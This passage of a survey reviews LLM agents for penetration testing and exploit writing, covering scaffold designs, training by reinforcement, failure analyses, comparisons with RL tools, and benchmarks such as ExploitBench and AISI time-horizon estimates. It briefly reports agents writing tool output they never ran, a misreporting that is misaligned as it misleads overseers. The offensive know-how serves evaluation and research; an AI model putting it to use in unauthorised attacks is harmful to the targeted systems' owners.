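3. An executor types the command into an attacking machine. If the output exceeds 8,000 characters, the language model extracts the important parts.
4. The planner judges whether the task succeeded, keeps the finished tasks and revises the rest of the plan.

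At the end of each phase, a summariser passes the main findings to the next agent, including what access the attacker now has.

With Llama 3.1 405B, VulnBot solved ten of the 33 tasks, compared with three for the model alone. Each task got five tries, and only 19 of the 165 runs succeeded, or about two successful runs for each task solved. VulnBot got the model to the exploitation phase more often, but most runs failed there. Compared with the model alone, failures during reconnaissance fell from 71 runs to nine, while failures during exploitation rose from 40 to 105.

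D-CIPHER, an agent for capture-the-flag exercises, has a related design. A planner assigns sub-tasks to executors, each of which starts afresh and sees only the five most recent messages. Without the planner, the share of exercises solved fell from 19% to 14%.

PentestGPT's developers also turned it from an adviser into an agent. The project's website describes a later release, "Agentic v1.0", that works from the first scan to the captured flag with minimal human intervention. It runs in an isolated environment with more than 20 security tools installed, and users can save and resume sessions.

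### Training the model

After changing the software around the model in VulnBot, Kong and some of the same colleagues tried changing the model itself in *Pentest-R1*. They started its training with more than 500 published solutions to practice machines, which they broke down into about 14,000 steps. Such write-ups give the commands and their results. To reconstruct the reasoning, the researchers had a second language model write a plausible thought before each command, and people checked the text.

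In the first round of training, the model received the steps of an attack up to a certain point and proposed the next command. Matching the expert's command exactly earned 1 point, and a similar command earned less. Correct formatting and step numbering earned up to 0.8 more. The model wrote four answers each time, and training made the above-average ones more likely. For example, if one answer matches the expert and scores 1.8, while the other three have the right format but the wrong command and score 0.8, the average is 1.05, so training makes the first answer more likely.

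This scoring gives a good command little credit if the expert used a different one. The second round avoided this problem by training the model on live capture-the-flag exercises. The model earned 1 point for capturing a flag and 0.1 for a command that ran successfully, and lost 0.1 for a command that failed.

The original model, with only eight billion parameters, solved one of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks within three tries. Either round of training alone raised this to three, and both together raised it to eight. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises, the full training raised the number solved from three to six. Training the model only to reproduce the experts' solutions did not improve its results on either test. GPT-4o solved seven AutoPenBench tasks, roughly the same as the fully trained small model, and the difference of one task could easily be luck.

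He and colleagues say the main obstacle to this kind of training is the number of practice attacks it needs. Successful attacks are rare, and the target has to be reset after each attempt. The older RL tools had the same problem, so their designers relied heavily on simulators.

### A planner outside the language model

CheckMate, the system in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, uses classical planning instead of having the language model plan. Classical planning describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and its effects, which are true afterwards. In the shop example, "exploit the publishing program" might have the precondition "the attacker knows the program's version" and the effect "the attacker has a command line on the web server". An ordinary program can then work out which actions are possible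 and which sequences lead to the goal.

Traditional planners need to know the effects of each action in advance, but a scan's results are unknown until it has run. CheckMate addresses this by pairing a planner with a language model. In each round, the planner lists the possible actions, the language model chooses one, and an LLM agent carries it out. Fixed rules or the language model then translate the output into facts the planner can use. The planner stores these facts outside the conversation, so they remain available however long the attack lasts.

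The researchers tested CheckMate and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of small environments that each contain software with a known flaw. CheckMate obtained an interactive command line in 88% of attempts. One target ran an old version of the messaging program ActiveMQ. In three steps, CheckMate scanned every port, confirmed the program's version and ran the matching Metasploit module. Claude Code took 26 steps, scanning the ports in several batches and repeatedly dropping one exploit to start on another.

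On 20 targets that CheckMate and Claude Code could both solve with the same model, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 per target, 53% less than Claude Code, and took 54% less time.

### Why agents fail

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, published in February 2026 by a team that included some of PentestGPT's creators, examined 200 failed attacks, 40 from each of five systems. Two researchers classified the failures independently, then settled their disagreements. In Type A failures, the agent had the right idea but lacked the tools or knowledge to carry it out, while in Type B failures it had what it needed but managed the attack badly.

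| Type | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B | Earlier findings forgotten | 18% |
| B | Early commitment to one route | 16% |
| B | Endless reconnaissance without an attack | 12% |
| B | Single steps completed but never joined together | 12% |

Type A accounts for 42% of the failures and Type B for 58%, but the balance depends on the length of the attack. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on XBOW, a set of 104 web-security exercises that typically take one to three steps. On GOAD, a practice Windows network of five machines where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of tools. A test of short exercises will therefore miss many of the problems that stop an agent on a company network.

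To check the classification, the researchers gave the original PentestGPT the tool instructions it lacked. Its score on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, as expected if many of its failures there were Type A.

Forgetting remained common even after context windows grew. Kong and colleagues studied two Llama models that could read 128,000 tokens at once, many times more than the early GPT-4. Lost context still caused 86 of 203 failures, a count that includes cases where the model failed to act on its first instructions. This is partly because models use a full window poorly. In a controlled test in the February 2026 study, accuracy fell from 94% with a lightly filled window to 78% when the window was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full.

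He and colleagues report that agents sometimes write lines of tool output without having run the tool. A score that records only whether the agent found the flag does not show this.

The February 2026 study attributes Type B failures mainly to one missing ability: the agents cannot judge how hard a route is while they are on it. Its remedy, PentestGPT v2, gives every open route a difficulty score:

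difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of steps remaining, relative to the other open routes. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate so far on that route. The agent attacks if the route scores below 0.3 and gathers more information if it scores above 0.6. The language model decides what to do for scores in between. The agent drops a route that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

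Suppose the agent has confirmed the flaw in the shop's publishing program and has an exploit for it. With H = 0.2, E = 0.8, C = 0.2 and S = 0.5, the score is 0.26, so the agent attacks. A guess that some other machine has a weak password might have H = 0.9 and E = 0.3. With the other values unchanged, the score is 0.62, so the agent looks for more evidence before attacking.

The researchers report that difficulty scoring cut the rate of Type B failures from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged. On a hard machine called Falafel, the original PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them. PentestGPT v2 stopped after repeated failures, found another way past the login page and eventually took full control of the machine.

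An agent can also fail by giving up too early. On a machine called PlayerTwo, which used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation, PentestGPT v2 correctly identified the service but abandoned it after three failed attempts. The score could not distinguish a hopeless route from an unfamiliar one.

### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

The February 2026 study argues that most earlier scaffolds made up for temporary weaknesses in the models, such as short context windows and poor knowledge of security tools, and that their benefits shrink as models improve. The study's own results on XBOW are the best test of this claim. They show the percentage of exercises solved, with the best of three trials in each case:

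| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 53 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 50 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 61 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 56 |
| Basic command-line agent | not tested | not tested | 54 |
| PentestGPT v2 | not tested | not tested | 85 |

The researchers conclude that the gap between the older systems fell by about half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. This is true in relative terms, since the best system scored 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o and 22.5% higher with GPT-5. In percentage points, however, the gap fell only from 12 to 9, and it was 11 with GPT-5.2. Most of the relative change came from all the systems scoring higher.

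Their second example is also weaker than it looks. They say that with GPT-5 the systems converged on solving seven or eight of the 13 machines from the original PentestGPT study. That leaves out a fifth system, Cochise, which specialises in corporate Windows networks and solved four with either model.

The basic command-line agent's result supports the claim better. The agent had a simple prompt and no penetration-testing features, yet it solved 54% of the exercises with GPT-5.2. The four older scaffolds scored between 50% and 61% with the same model, so their specialised design gave at most a seven-point advantage, and two of them did no better than the basic agent.

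The main counter-evidence is PentestGPT v2, which scored 85% on XBOW with the same model. The researchers added its parts to a basic agent one at a time. Better tool interfaces raised the score from 54% to 68%, difficulty scoring and the search method based on it raised it to 77%, and a separate memory for findings raised it to 85%. On the GOAD network, the better tool interfaces made no difference, but the other two additions each let the agent compromise one more machine, raising the total from two of five to four.

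These gains may be somewhat inflated. The researchers were testing their own system, and they ran the competing systems with default settings that those systems' developers might have improved. This is less of a problem for the step-by-step comparison, which involves only the researchers' own agent. GPT-5.2 is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may need less help with memory and planning.

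The CheckMate study, from a different group, provides evidence for both sides. Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5 outperformed four systems built specifically for penetration testing, without being adapted for the purpose. The comparison does not isolate the scaffold, because the other systems ran on other models. But Claude Code is itself a scaffold, and when the researchers replaced it with another general agent, OpenInterpreter, while keeping Sonnet 4.5, the system could no longer identify an exploitable weakness on any target. The same happened when they kept Claude Code and switched to the weaker model o4-mini. Adding CheckMate's planner raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from Claude Code's 75% to 100%.

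AutoPenBench allows a rough comparison of scaffolding and training. VulnBot's scaffold raised Llama 3.1 405B from three solved tasks to ten, and training raised the small model behind *Pentest-R1* from one to eight. Both models gained seven tasks, but the VulnBot runs allowed five tries per task and the *Pentest-R1* runs only three.

The claim therefore holds for many of the older specialised scaffolds but not for scaffolds in general. Capable models no longer need much of the help that PentestGPT's modules gave GPT-4, but long attacks still benefit from a reliable record of findings and a good rule for when to change course. Test scores therefore reflect the scaffold as well as the model. GPT-5.2 scored 53% on XBOW with the original PentestGPT, 32 points lower than with PentestGPT v2.

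## Generality: from choosing a known exploit to writing a new one

How general an attack tool can be depends largely on where its exploits come from. Suppose the furniture shop runs three pieces of flawed software. The old publishing program has a well-known flaw, and Metasploit includes a ready-made exploit for it. The file server's maker announced a flaw last week and released a patch (a correction to the code), but nobody has published an exploit yet. The website's order form, which the owner's nephew wrote, has a flaw that nobody knows about.

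A tool that only chooses among ready-made exploits can get in only through the publishing program. Breaking into the file server requires a tool that can write an exploit for a known vulnerability. Getting in through the order form requires one that can find an unknown vulnerability, often called a zero-day.

### Choosing, writing and finding

A tool can have one of these abilities without the others. Fuzzers, which feed a program random or distorted input until it crashes, have found flaws for decades, but to turn a crash into a break-in, an attacker still has to control what the program does when it fails. A patch makes an exploit easier to write because the difference between the old code and the new shows where the flaw was.

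The RL tools, from DeepExploit to the programs trained in NASim, only choose among known exploits. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* describes the same limit in attack systems without language models in general, whose commands cover a very narrow range, such as a small set of Metasploit exploits. An LLM agent with a command line can at least attempt all three tasks, since it can read source code, write a program, run it and correct it.

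Some LLM agents give up most of this freedom. Li and colleagues' APT-Agent replaces any Metasploit module name its language model invents with the closest real one. This repairs many mistakes, but it also limits the tool to exploits that people have already written. In generality, APT-Agent is therefore comparable to DeepExploit, which does not use a language model.

### Why more training cannot extend a fixed list

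Let L be the list of exploits a tool can choose from. However well the tool has learned to choose,

P(break-in) ≤ P(the target has at least one weakness that an exploit in L fits).

The right-hand side depends on the list and the targets but not on the policy. If 30% of companies have a weakness that an exploit on the list works against, the best possible policy breaks into 30% of them. Training can bring a tool closer to that figure and reduce failed attempts, but the tool still cannot break in through the nephew's order form, because no sequence of listed exploits works there.

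People can extend what these tools can attack by adding exploits, as Metasploit's contributors regularly do, but the added generality then comes from the contributors. A tool like DeepExploit may also need retraining, since its neural network has learned nothing about when to use the new exploits.

A language model also picks from a fixed list at each step, but its list consists of tokens, which can combine into any program that a person could type, rather than ready-made exploits, which can only be run in different orders. A designer could remove this limit from an RL tool by letting it type individual characters. However, a standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁵, possible 200-character programs, and almost none of them earn a reward. A tool that started by typing at random would never succeed, so it would have no successes to learn from. A language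 model has already learned from human code which strings make sense, so its first attempts are close to working programs.

Even without a ceiling, a model may fail because it lacks the skill or runs out of time or money. A better model or a longer run can overcome those limits without anyone adding the missing exploit.

### Machines that wrote exploits before language models

Software was writing exploits well before language models could. In 2011, Thanassis Avgerinos, David Brumley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented AEG, short for automatic exploit generation. They ran it on 14 open-source programs and it produced 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unreported vulnerabilities.

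AEG relied on program analysis, mainly a method called symbolic execution. The system runs a program with unknowns in place of actual input, much as algebra uses x in place of a number. At each branch in the code, it records the condition the input must meet for the program to take that branch, for example "longer than 64 characters". If a path lets the input overwrite memory that controls what the program does next, the system adds the condition that the value written there must lead to the attacker's code. An equation solver then looks for an input that meets all the conditions, and that input is the exploit.

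The number of paths is the main obstacle. A program with 30 independent yes/no branches has 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) paths, and real programs have far more branches. The method also needs a precise definition of the flaw it searches for. AEG could recognise certain memory errors because they have such a definition, but an administrator's reused password does not violate any rule of the program.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used its Cyber Grand Challenge to test how far such methods could go. In the 2016 final, seven systems competed without human help to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove that the flaws were exploitable, and repair their own copies. They had only the compiled programs, without the source code. A system could prove that a flaw was exploitable by taking control of specified parts of the processor or by reading data from a protected area of memory. The winner,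 Mayhem, combined symbolic execution with fuzzing and came from a company Brumley had co-founded. It then entered the human capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last.

The contest therefore covered finding vulnerabilities as well as writing exploits, and none of the finalists had a catalogue to draw on. DARPA made this possible by keeping the environment very small. The programs ran on an operating system designed for the event, which had seven system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. The organisers had written the programs for the contest, and the programs had no files to open.

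These systems show that automated tools need not depend on a fixed list, as the early RL tools did. Mayhem could handle a program it had never seen, provided the program ran on a supported system and the flaw was of a kind its designers had defined. But it could not read a manual, guess that a backup folder might contain passwords, or work out that a shop's checkout accepts negative prices. LLM agents can try all of these, and they can also run fuzzers and program-analysis tools from the command line.

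### RL tools and LLM agents on the same targets

No published experiment appears to have directly compared RL tools and LLM agents on the same real machines while letting the agents write their own exploits. A few studies have compared them in simulators, where both choose from the same actions, so the results cover only planning and adaptation.

The most informative paper is *Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2023), which introduced NetSecGame, the data-theft simulator that Ondřej and colleagues later used. The small network had five servers and one office computer, and the full network had five of each. In some runs, a simulated defender ended the attack if it detected a suspicious pattern, such as many similar actions in a row.

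The RL agent used Q-learning with a table and trained on 50,000 practice attacks. The LLM agent used GPT-4 without any training on the network. At every step, one prompt asked the model to reason about the situation and another asked it to choose an action. It made 30 attacks in each setting. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded within 60 steps:

| Agent | Small network, no defender | Small network, defender | Full network, no defender | Full network, defender |
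|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13% | 3% | 19% | 2% |
| Random actions, no repeats | 55% | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| Q-learning | 67% | 78% | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 50% |

Without a defender, GPT-4 easily beat the Q-learning agent, even though it had the harder task. GPT-4's targets had new addresses in every run, while the Q-learning agent's targets kept the same addresses because it could not cope with changes. With a defender on the full network, the Q-learning agent did better. It lost 50 points when detected, so it had a reason to learn to avoid whatever triggered the defender. GPT-4's instructions did not tell it how to avoid detection, it carried nothing over from one attack to the next, and it sometimes scanned every machine in turn, which could trigger the defender. With 30 runs, the margin of error on GPT-4's 50% success rate is about ±18 percentage points,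 so Q-learning's lead of 21 percentage points is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Rigaki and colleagues also used a ten-machine chain in CyberBattleSim. GPT-4 and a deep Q-learning agent both won every time, but the Q-learning agent needed about 22 steps on average and GPT-4 needed 31. GPT-4 at first tended to declare victory one machine too early. The researchers fixed this by telling it, falsely, that the network had more than 20 computers.

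*Exploring LLMs for Cybersecurity*, the Stratosphere IPS research group's summary of an extended version of the study, reports that LLM agents outperformed traditional RL agents and that their best result in the hardest defended setting was 53.3%. The 2023 results support the first claim for undefended networks, but not for the full network with a defender, where Q-learning reached 71%.

A second comparison, Yan, Zhang and Huang's *Depending on yourself when you should* (2024), used a simulated network of 13 machines where a defender tried to remove the attacker. It compared an agent built on GPT-3.5 with three RL agents, each trained on 4,000 practice attacks. The best RL agent scored faster early in each attack because it had learned where the valuable machines were. From about step 53 of each 100-step attack, the LLM agent gained more per step, while the RL agents kept repeating a single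 action. A combined system, in which the LLM agent could take suggestions from the best RL agent, beat both.

That result should be discounted somewhat, because the averages come from five runs and Yan and colleagues left the RL algorithms on default settings. They also gave the LLM agent a component, which the RL agents lacked, that detected repeated actions and removed them from its options. The LLM agent's late lead may be due as much to that component as to the language model.

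*Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues, 2026) claims a much larger advantage. It reports that attack scripts written by a language model succeeded in up to 94.5% of their runs on six simulated networks and ran 25,000 to 50,000 times faster than an RL agent could be trained. The comparison is unfair because the language model received the full configuration of each network, including which exploits worked on which services, and was told to write a program that imitated the network and reported whether it had been compromised. The script that scored 94.5% also started from machines the attacker already controlled. The speed figure compares the running time of a finished script with the time an RL agent needs to learn from scratch, and the paper records only one Q-learning outcome for each network.

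Li and colleagues instead compare the two families with a table of features. They credit four RL systems with full automation but mark them down for needing expert set-up and for poor memory over long attacks. Of the five LLM systems, only their own APT-Agent gets full marks. The table's columns match the problems they built APT-Agent to solve, and none measures the range of targets a tool can handle. They also did not run any RL tools. APT-Agent succeeded in 84% of its attempts against seven services on Metasploitable2, the practice machine that the *GAIL-PT* study also used for DeepExploit. But DeepExploit had 200,000 practice attacks on that machine, and the study scored it mainly by reward, so the results cannot be compared directly.

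Separate tests suggest that when both kinds of agent choose from the same list, language models adapt better to an unfamiliar network, while a trained RL agent can do better where it has had a chance to learn the defender's habits. Ondřej and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that language models adapt better, because they changed only the network's addresses, whereas other studies often change the size, goal and layout together. Exploit writing needs no head-to-head test to predict the result, because an RL tool with a fixed list would fail any task for which nobody had already supplied an exploit.

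### Early tests on known vulnerabilities

The evidence on exploit writing therefore comes only from tests of LLM agents. The earliest benchmark of known vulnerabilities listed in the survey by He and colleagues is a 2024 study by Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois. They collected 15 published vulnerabilities and gave an agent built on GPT-4 the public description of each. The agent exploited 13 with the descriptions and one without them. The other models in the study exploited none, even with the descriptions. The test is tiny and long out of date, but the drop from 13 to one shows that exploiting a flaw was much easier for GPT-4 than finding it.

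CVE-Bench (2025) tests agents on 40 vulnerabilities in real web applications. The agent gets access to a working copy of the application, with or without a short description of the flaw. It succeeds if an automatic check confirms that it caused one of eight kinds of harm, such as reading private files or logging in as an administrator. The best agents at the time had success rates of up to 13%, which can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

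CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In its main setting, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the unpatched source code, and has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched version. He et al. report a best score of 17.9% for 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public.

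Scores on CyberGym have risen steeply, but crashing a program doesn't show whether the model could have taken control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) aims to measure how far models can get from a crash towards control. Brumley also worked on AEG and Mayhem.

### ExploitBench and the steps after a crash

ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google has hardened V8 heavily because every website a person visits can send it code. One defence is a sandbox, which keeps an attacker who has corrupted some of V8's memory inside a closed area. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind, even if the flaw is already public.

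The agent receives a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, the full source code and the usual programming tools, but no example exploit. The benchmark therefore tests whether the agent can write an exploit, not whether it can find the flaw. The agent has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of money or hours so that a model does not lose points because its provider is expensive or slow.

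The benchmark defines 16 capabilities, in five groups that follow the order in which a human expert would usually work:

1. run the flawed part of the code;
2. trigger the flaw, for example with a crash;
3. read and change memory inside the sandbox at will;
4. read or change memory outside it;
5. redirect the program and finally run code of the attacker's choice.

ExploitBench's automatic grader tests each capability on clean copies of V8. To demonstrate the last capability, the attacker's code must perform a specific action with a random value that changes every time, and it must succeed in three rounds out of three, so an agent cannot pass by claiming that its exploit works or by printing the expected answer. The standard is also stricter than that of ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. ExploitGym's V8 tasks accept any route that ends in running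 a protected helper program, while ExploitBench requires the attacker's code to run in the part of V8 that a malicious web page would reach.

Lee and Brumley tested nine models, with three tries per flaw, and counted a capability if any try achieved it. These are the results for five of the models, as the number of flaws out of 41:

| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory in the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran own code |
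|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that measured only crashes would have shown a moderate difference between GPT-5.5, at 27, and Mythos Preview, at 37. On running code, Mythos Preview scored 18 and GPT-5.5 scored zero. The models that stopped early had often used only part of their 300 turns, so allowing more turns would probably not have closed the gap.

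The weaker models did best on flaws in the part of V8 that handles WebAssembly, a compact code format, where the relevant code is small and self-contained. They rarely made progress on flaws in the compiler, which depend on how several stages of processing interact. Mythos Preview succeeded on both. In its successful attacks, it usually controlled memory inside the sandbox by turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. Its attempts cost $204 each on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

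Scaffolding made little difference at the highest level of exploitation. GPT-5.5 ran its own code for one flaw when it was used in Codex, OpenAI's own command-line program. Reminders during the attempt raised the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox from 13 to 22. They lowered the same count for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs broke off with technical errors, and lowered Mythos Preview's complete exploits from 18 to 16.

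### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the leading US models. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

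The overall score includes partial progress, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing an exploit. It ran its own code for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. In May, only one unreleased model had come close to 20, though the two tests may have been set up differently. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

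Kimi K3 is no longer Moonshot's best model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor, which became available as an open-weight model in November, matched a leading Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Those tests measured attacks across whole networks, which a model can do well without writing exploits for hardened software, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may rank differently on ExploitBench.

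### Answers in the training data

All of these tests use known flaws, and people publish the flaws they find, so the solution may have been in a model's training data. If so, a test of exploit writing partly measures recall, which is closer to choosing a ready-made exploit than to writing a new one.

He et al. describe CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark whose creators detected 71 cases in which a model had apparently memorised an answer. Success fell by 29% when they removed those cases. Some developers also train models on solutions deliberately. Cipher, a small model for penetration testing, was trained on 300 published solutions to HackTheBox machines, so its results on HackTheBox would be hard to interpret.

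The CheckMate tests excluded HackTheBox for this reason and used Vulhub targets with all identifying names removed. This stops a model from recognising a target by its label, but the model can still use what it has read about the underlying flaw, and Vulhub publishes instructions for many of its targets. Metasploitable2, which APT-Agent attacked, is older and has featured in many tutorials.

A criminal using an LLM agent benefits from whatever the model remembers, so recall is part of the threat from known vulnerabilities. But a test score that depends on recall is misleading as evidence of how well the agent can exploit new vulnerabilities.

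ExploitBench's random values defeat an exploit copied with fixed memory addresses, but a model's training data could still have included the general method for exploiting a particular flaw. Memorisation alone is also unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's results, because the eight public models probably trained on much of the same public writing about V8 and managed only one complete exploit between them. However, a larger model may memorise more of its training data, so this comparison is not conclusive.

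### New vulnerabilities in real software

Previously unknown flaws avoid the problem of leaked answers because no answers existed beforehand. The software's maintainers also have to agree that the flaw is real and repair it, which is a form of confirmation that benchmarks lack.

The clearest counts come from Firefox. Early in 2026 Anthropic spent two weeks searching the browser's code with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, confirmed 22 vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity. In April Mozilla announced that its newest release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. The two searches may have differed in length and cost, so the counts do not give a rate of improvement. An attacker also could not necessarily use every confirmed vulnerability.

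Anthropic also had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for the flaws it had found in Firefox. After several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, it succeeded with two of the flaws, and only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its normal defences. For GPT-4 in 2024, finding a flaw was much harder than exploiting one from a description, but Opus 4.6, working on a hardened browser two years later, had more trouble writing exploits than finding flaws.

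## Autonomy: how much an agent decides and does without a person

DeepExploit's project description called it "fully automated" in 2018, and the tool did attack servers largely without a person, at least once someone had set it up. This is weak evidence that the autonomy of LLM agents is nothing new, because autonomy also depends on how many decisions a system makes and how difficult its tasks are. A system can run without a person and still make very few decisions, or it can make many decisions but only on tasks that an expert would finish in minutes.

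### Nobody at the keyboard

Programs were breaking into computers with nobody at the keyboard long before DeepExploit, but autonomy also depends on how much a program decides for itself. In 1988 the Morris worm spread through thousands of computers on the early internet, and its author could not stop it. The worm used the same few built-in methods everywhere, and its author had made all the important decisions before releasing it.

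One way to judge how much a system decides is to look at what people decided in advance. In DeepExploit, the neural network chose which payload to use, but Takaesu had fixed the order of the stages and defined success, and Metasploit's contributors had written every exploit. An LLM agent given a command line and told only to get the furniture shop's customer orders has far more to decide. It must choose which machine to examine first, whether a settings file is worth opening, whether to write a program or look for an existing one, and when to give up on a line of attack.

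In the original PentestGPT, the language model drew up the plan and wrote the commands, but a person had to type each one in. PentestGPT was therefore less autonomous than DeepExploit in execution but more autonomous in planning, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale.

The amount of human help also varies. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI testers investigate what a model needs to solve a hard task. The scaffold normally prompts the agent after each tool call to continue as it thinks best, but in these sessions a tester can give it a hint at that point. This shows roughly how close the agent is to working alone, though it doesn't produce a score. An agent that needs one hint in a day-long attack is nearly autonomous, but it is still an assistant if it needs one every ten minutes.

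Task length is also separate from autonomy. A program that tries 10,000 exploits may run for days, but each try is a short task that doesn't depend on the others. The furniture shop attack is a longer task because a later step depends on an earlier one. The password on the web server is useful only if the attacker still remembers it hours later and thinks to try it on the file server.

| System | Who runs the commands | What the system decides | What it carries through |
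|---|---|---|---|
| DeepExploit | The tool | Which payload to use | One exploit, then the same again on the next machine |
| Original PentestGPT | A person | The plan and the commands | An attack on one practice machine |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's hardest test | The agent | Everything after the goal | The takeover of a simulated company network |

Counting steps is a poor way to compare the entries in the last column, because a step in the simulator NASim is one scan or one exploit, whereas an LLM agent might write and run a whole program in one step. Researchers therefore measure task length by the time a human expert would need.

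### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the method, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits METR for the approach behind AISI's estimate for cyber tasks.

The researchers first collect tasks of different lengths and time experts on them, or ask experts to estimate the time. They then run the model several times on each task and fit a curve to its successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

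P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here P(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes an expert time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the logarithm is 0 and the probability is 1/2. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of task length, so going from five minutes to ten has the same effect as going from five hours to ten.

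Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a slope of 1 per doubling of task length. Its predicted success rates are:

| Expert time | 16 minutes | 32 minutes | 64 minutes | 128 minutes | 256 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The 80% horizon lies between 16 and 32 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the exponent must satisfy

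log₂(64/t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386,

which gives t = 64 / 2^1.386, or about 24 minutes. The same model has a 99% horizon of under three minutes. "This model can do hour-long tasks" and "this model can be trusted with tasks of about two and a half minutes" would both be fair descriptions of it.

The 80% horizon depends on the slope as well as the 50% horizon. For the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 40 minutes with a slope of 2 and about 9 minutes with a slope of 0.5. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon is therefore meaningless. But if the slope is the same for every model, the ratio between the two horizons is constant, and both double at the same pace.

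A time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can run, and the model may finish much sooner or later. A model also can't necessarily do everything an expert does in that time. AISI's researchers found that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI bases its cyber estimates on self-contained tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness. The tasks test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and that the lengths of the rest are expert estimates. Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, AISI estimated an 80%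 horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

AISI's doubling times come from another curve, fitted across models instead of across tasks. The researchers take the most capable models at each point in time and fit an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(m) = H₀ · 2^(m/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. Growth over a year is therefore 2^(12/d). Applied to a starting horizon of 16 minutes, AISI's two estimates give:

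| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 45 minutes |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 94 minutes |

Over two years, the slower rate would produce 8-fold growth and the faster one about 34-fold. These figures only illustrate the rates, and AISI does not offer its curve as a forecast.

The two estimates cover different periods. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a rise in the 50% horizon from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. At one doubling every eight months, a five-minute horizon would reach 67 minutes in 30 months. The February estimate starts only in late 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Much of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 probably comes from leaving out the slower years before these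 models, so it doesn't show that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. AISI had also described eight months as an upper bound, so the shorter figure does not contradict it.

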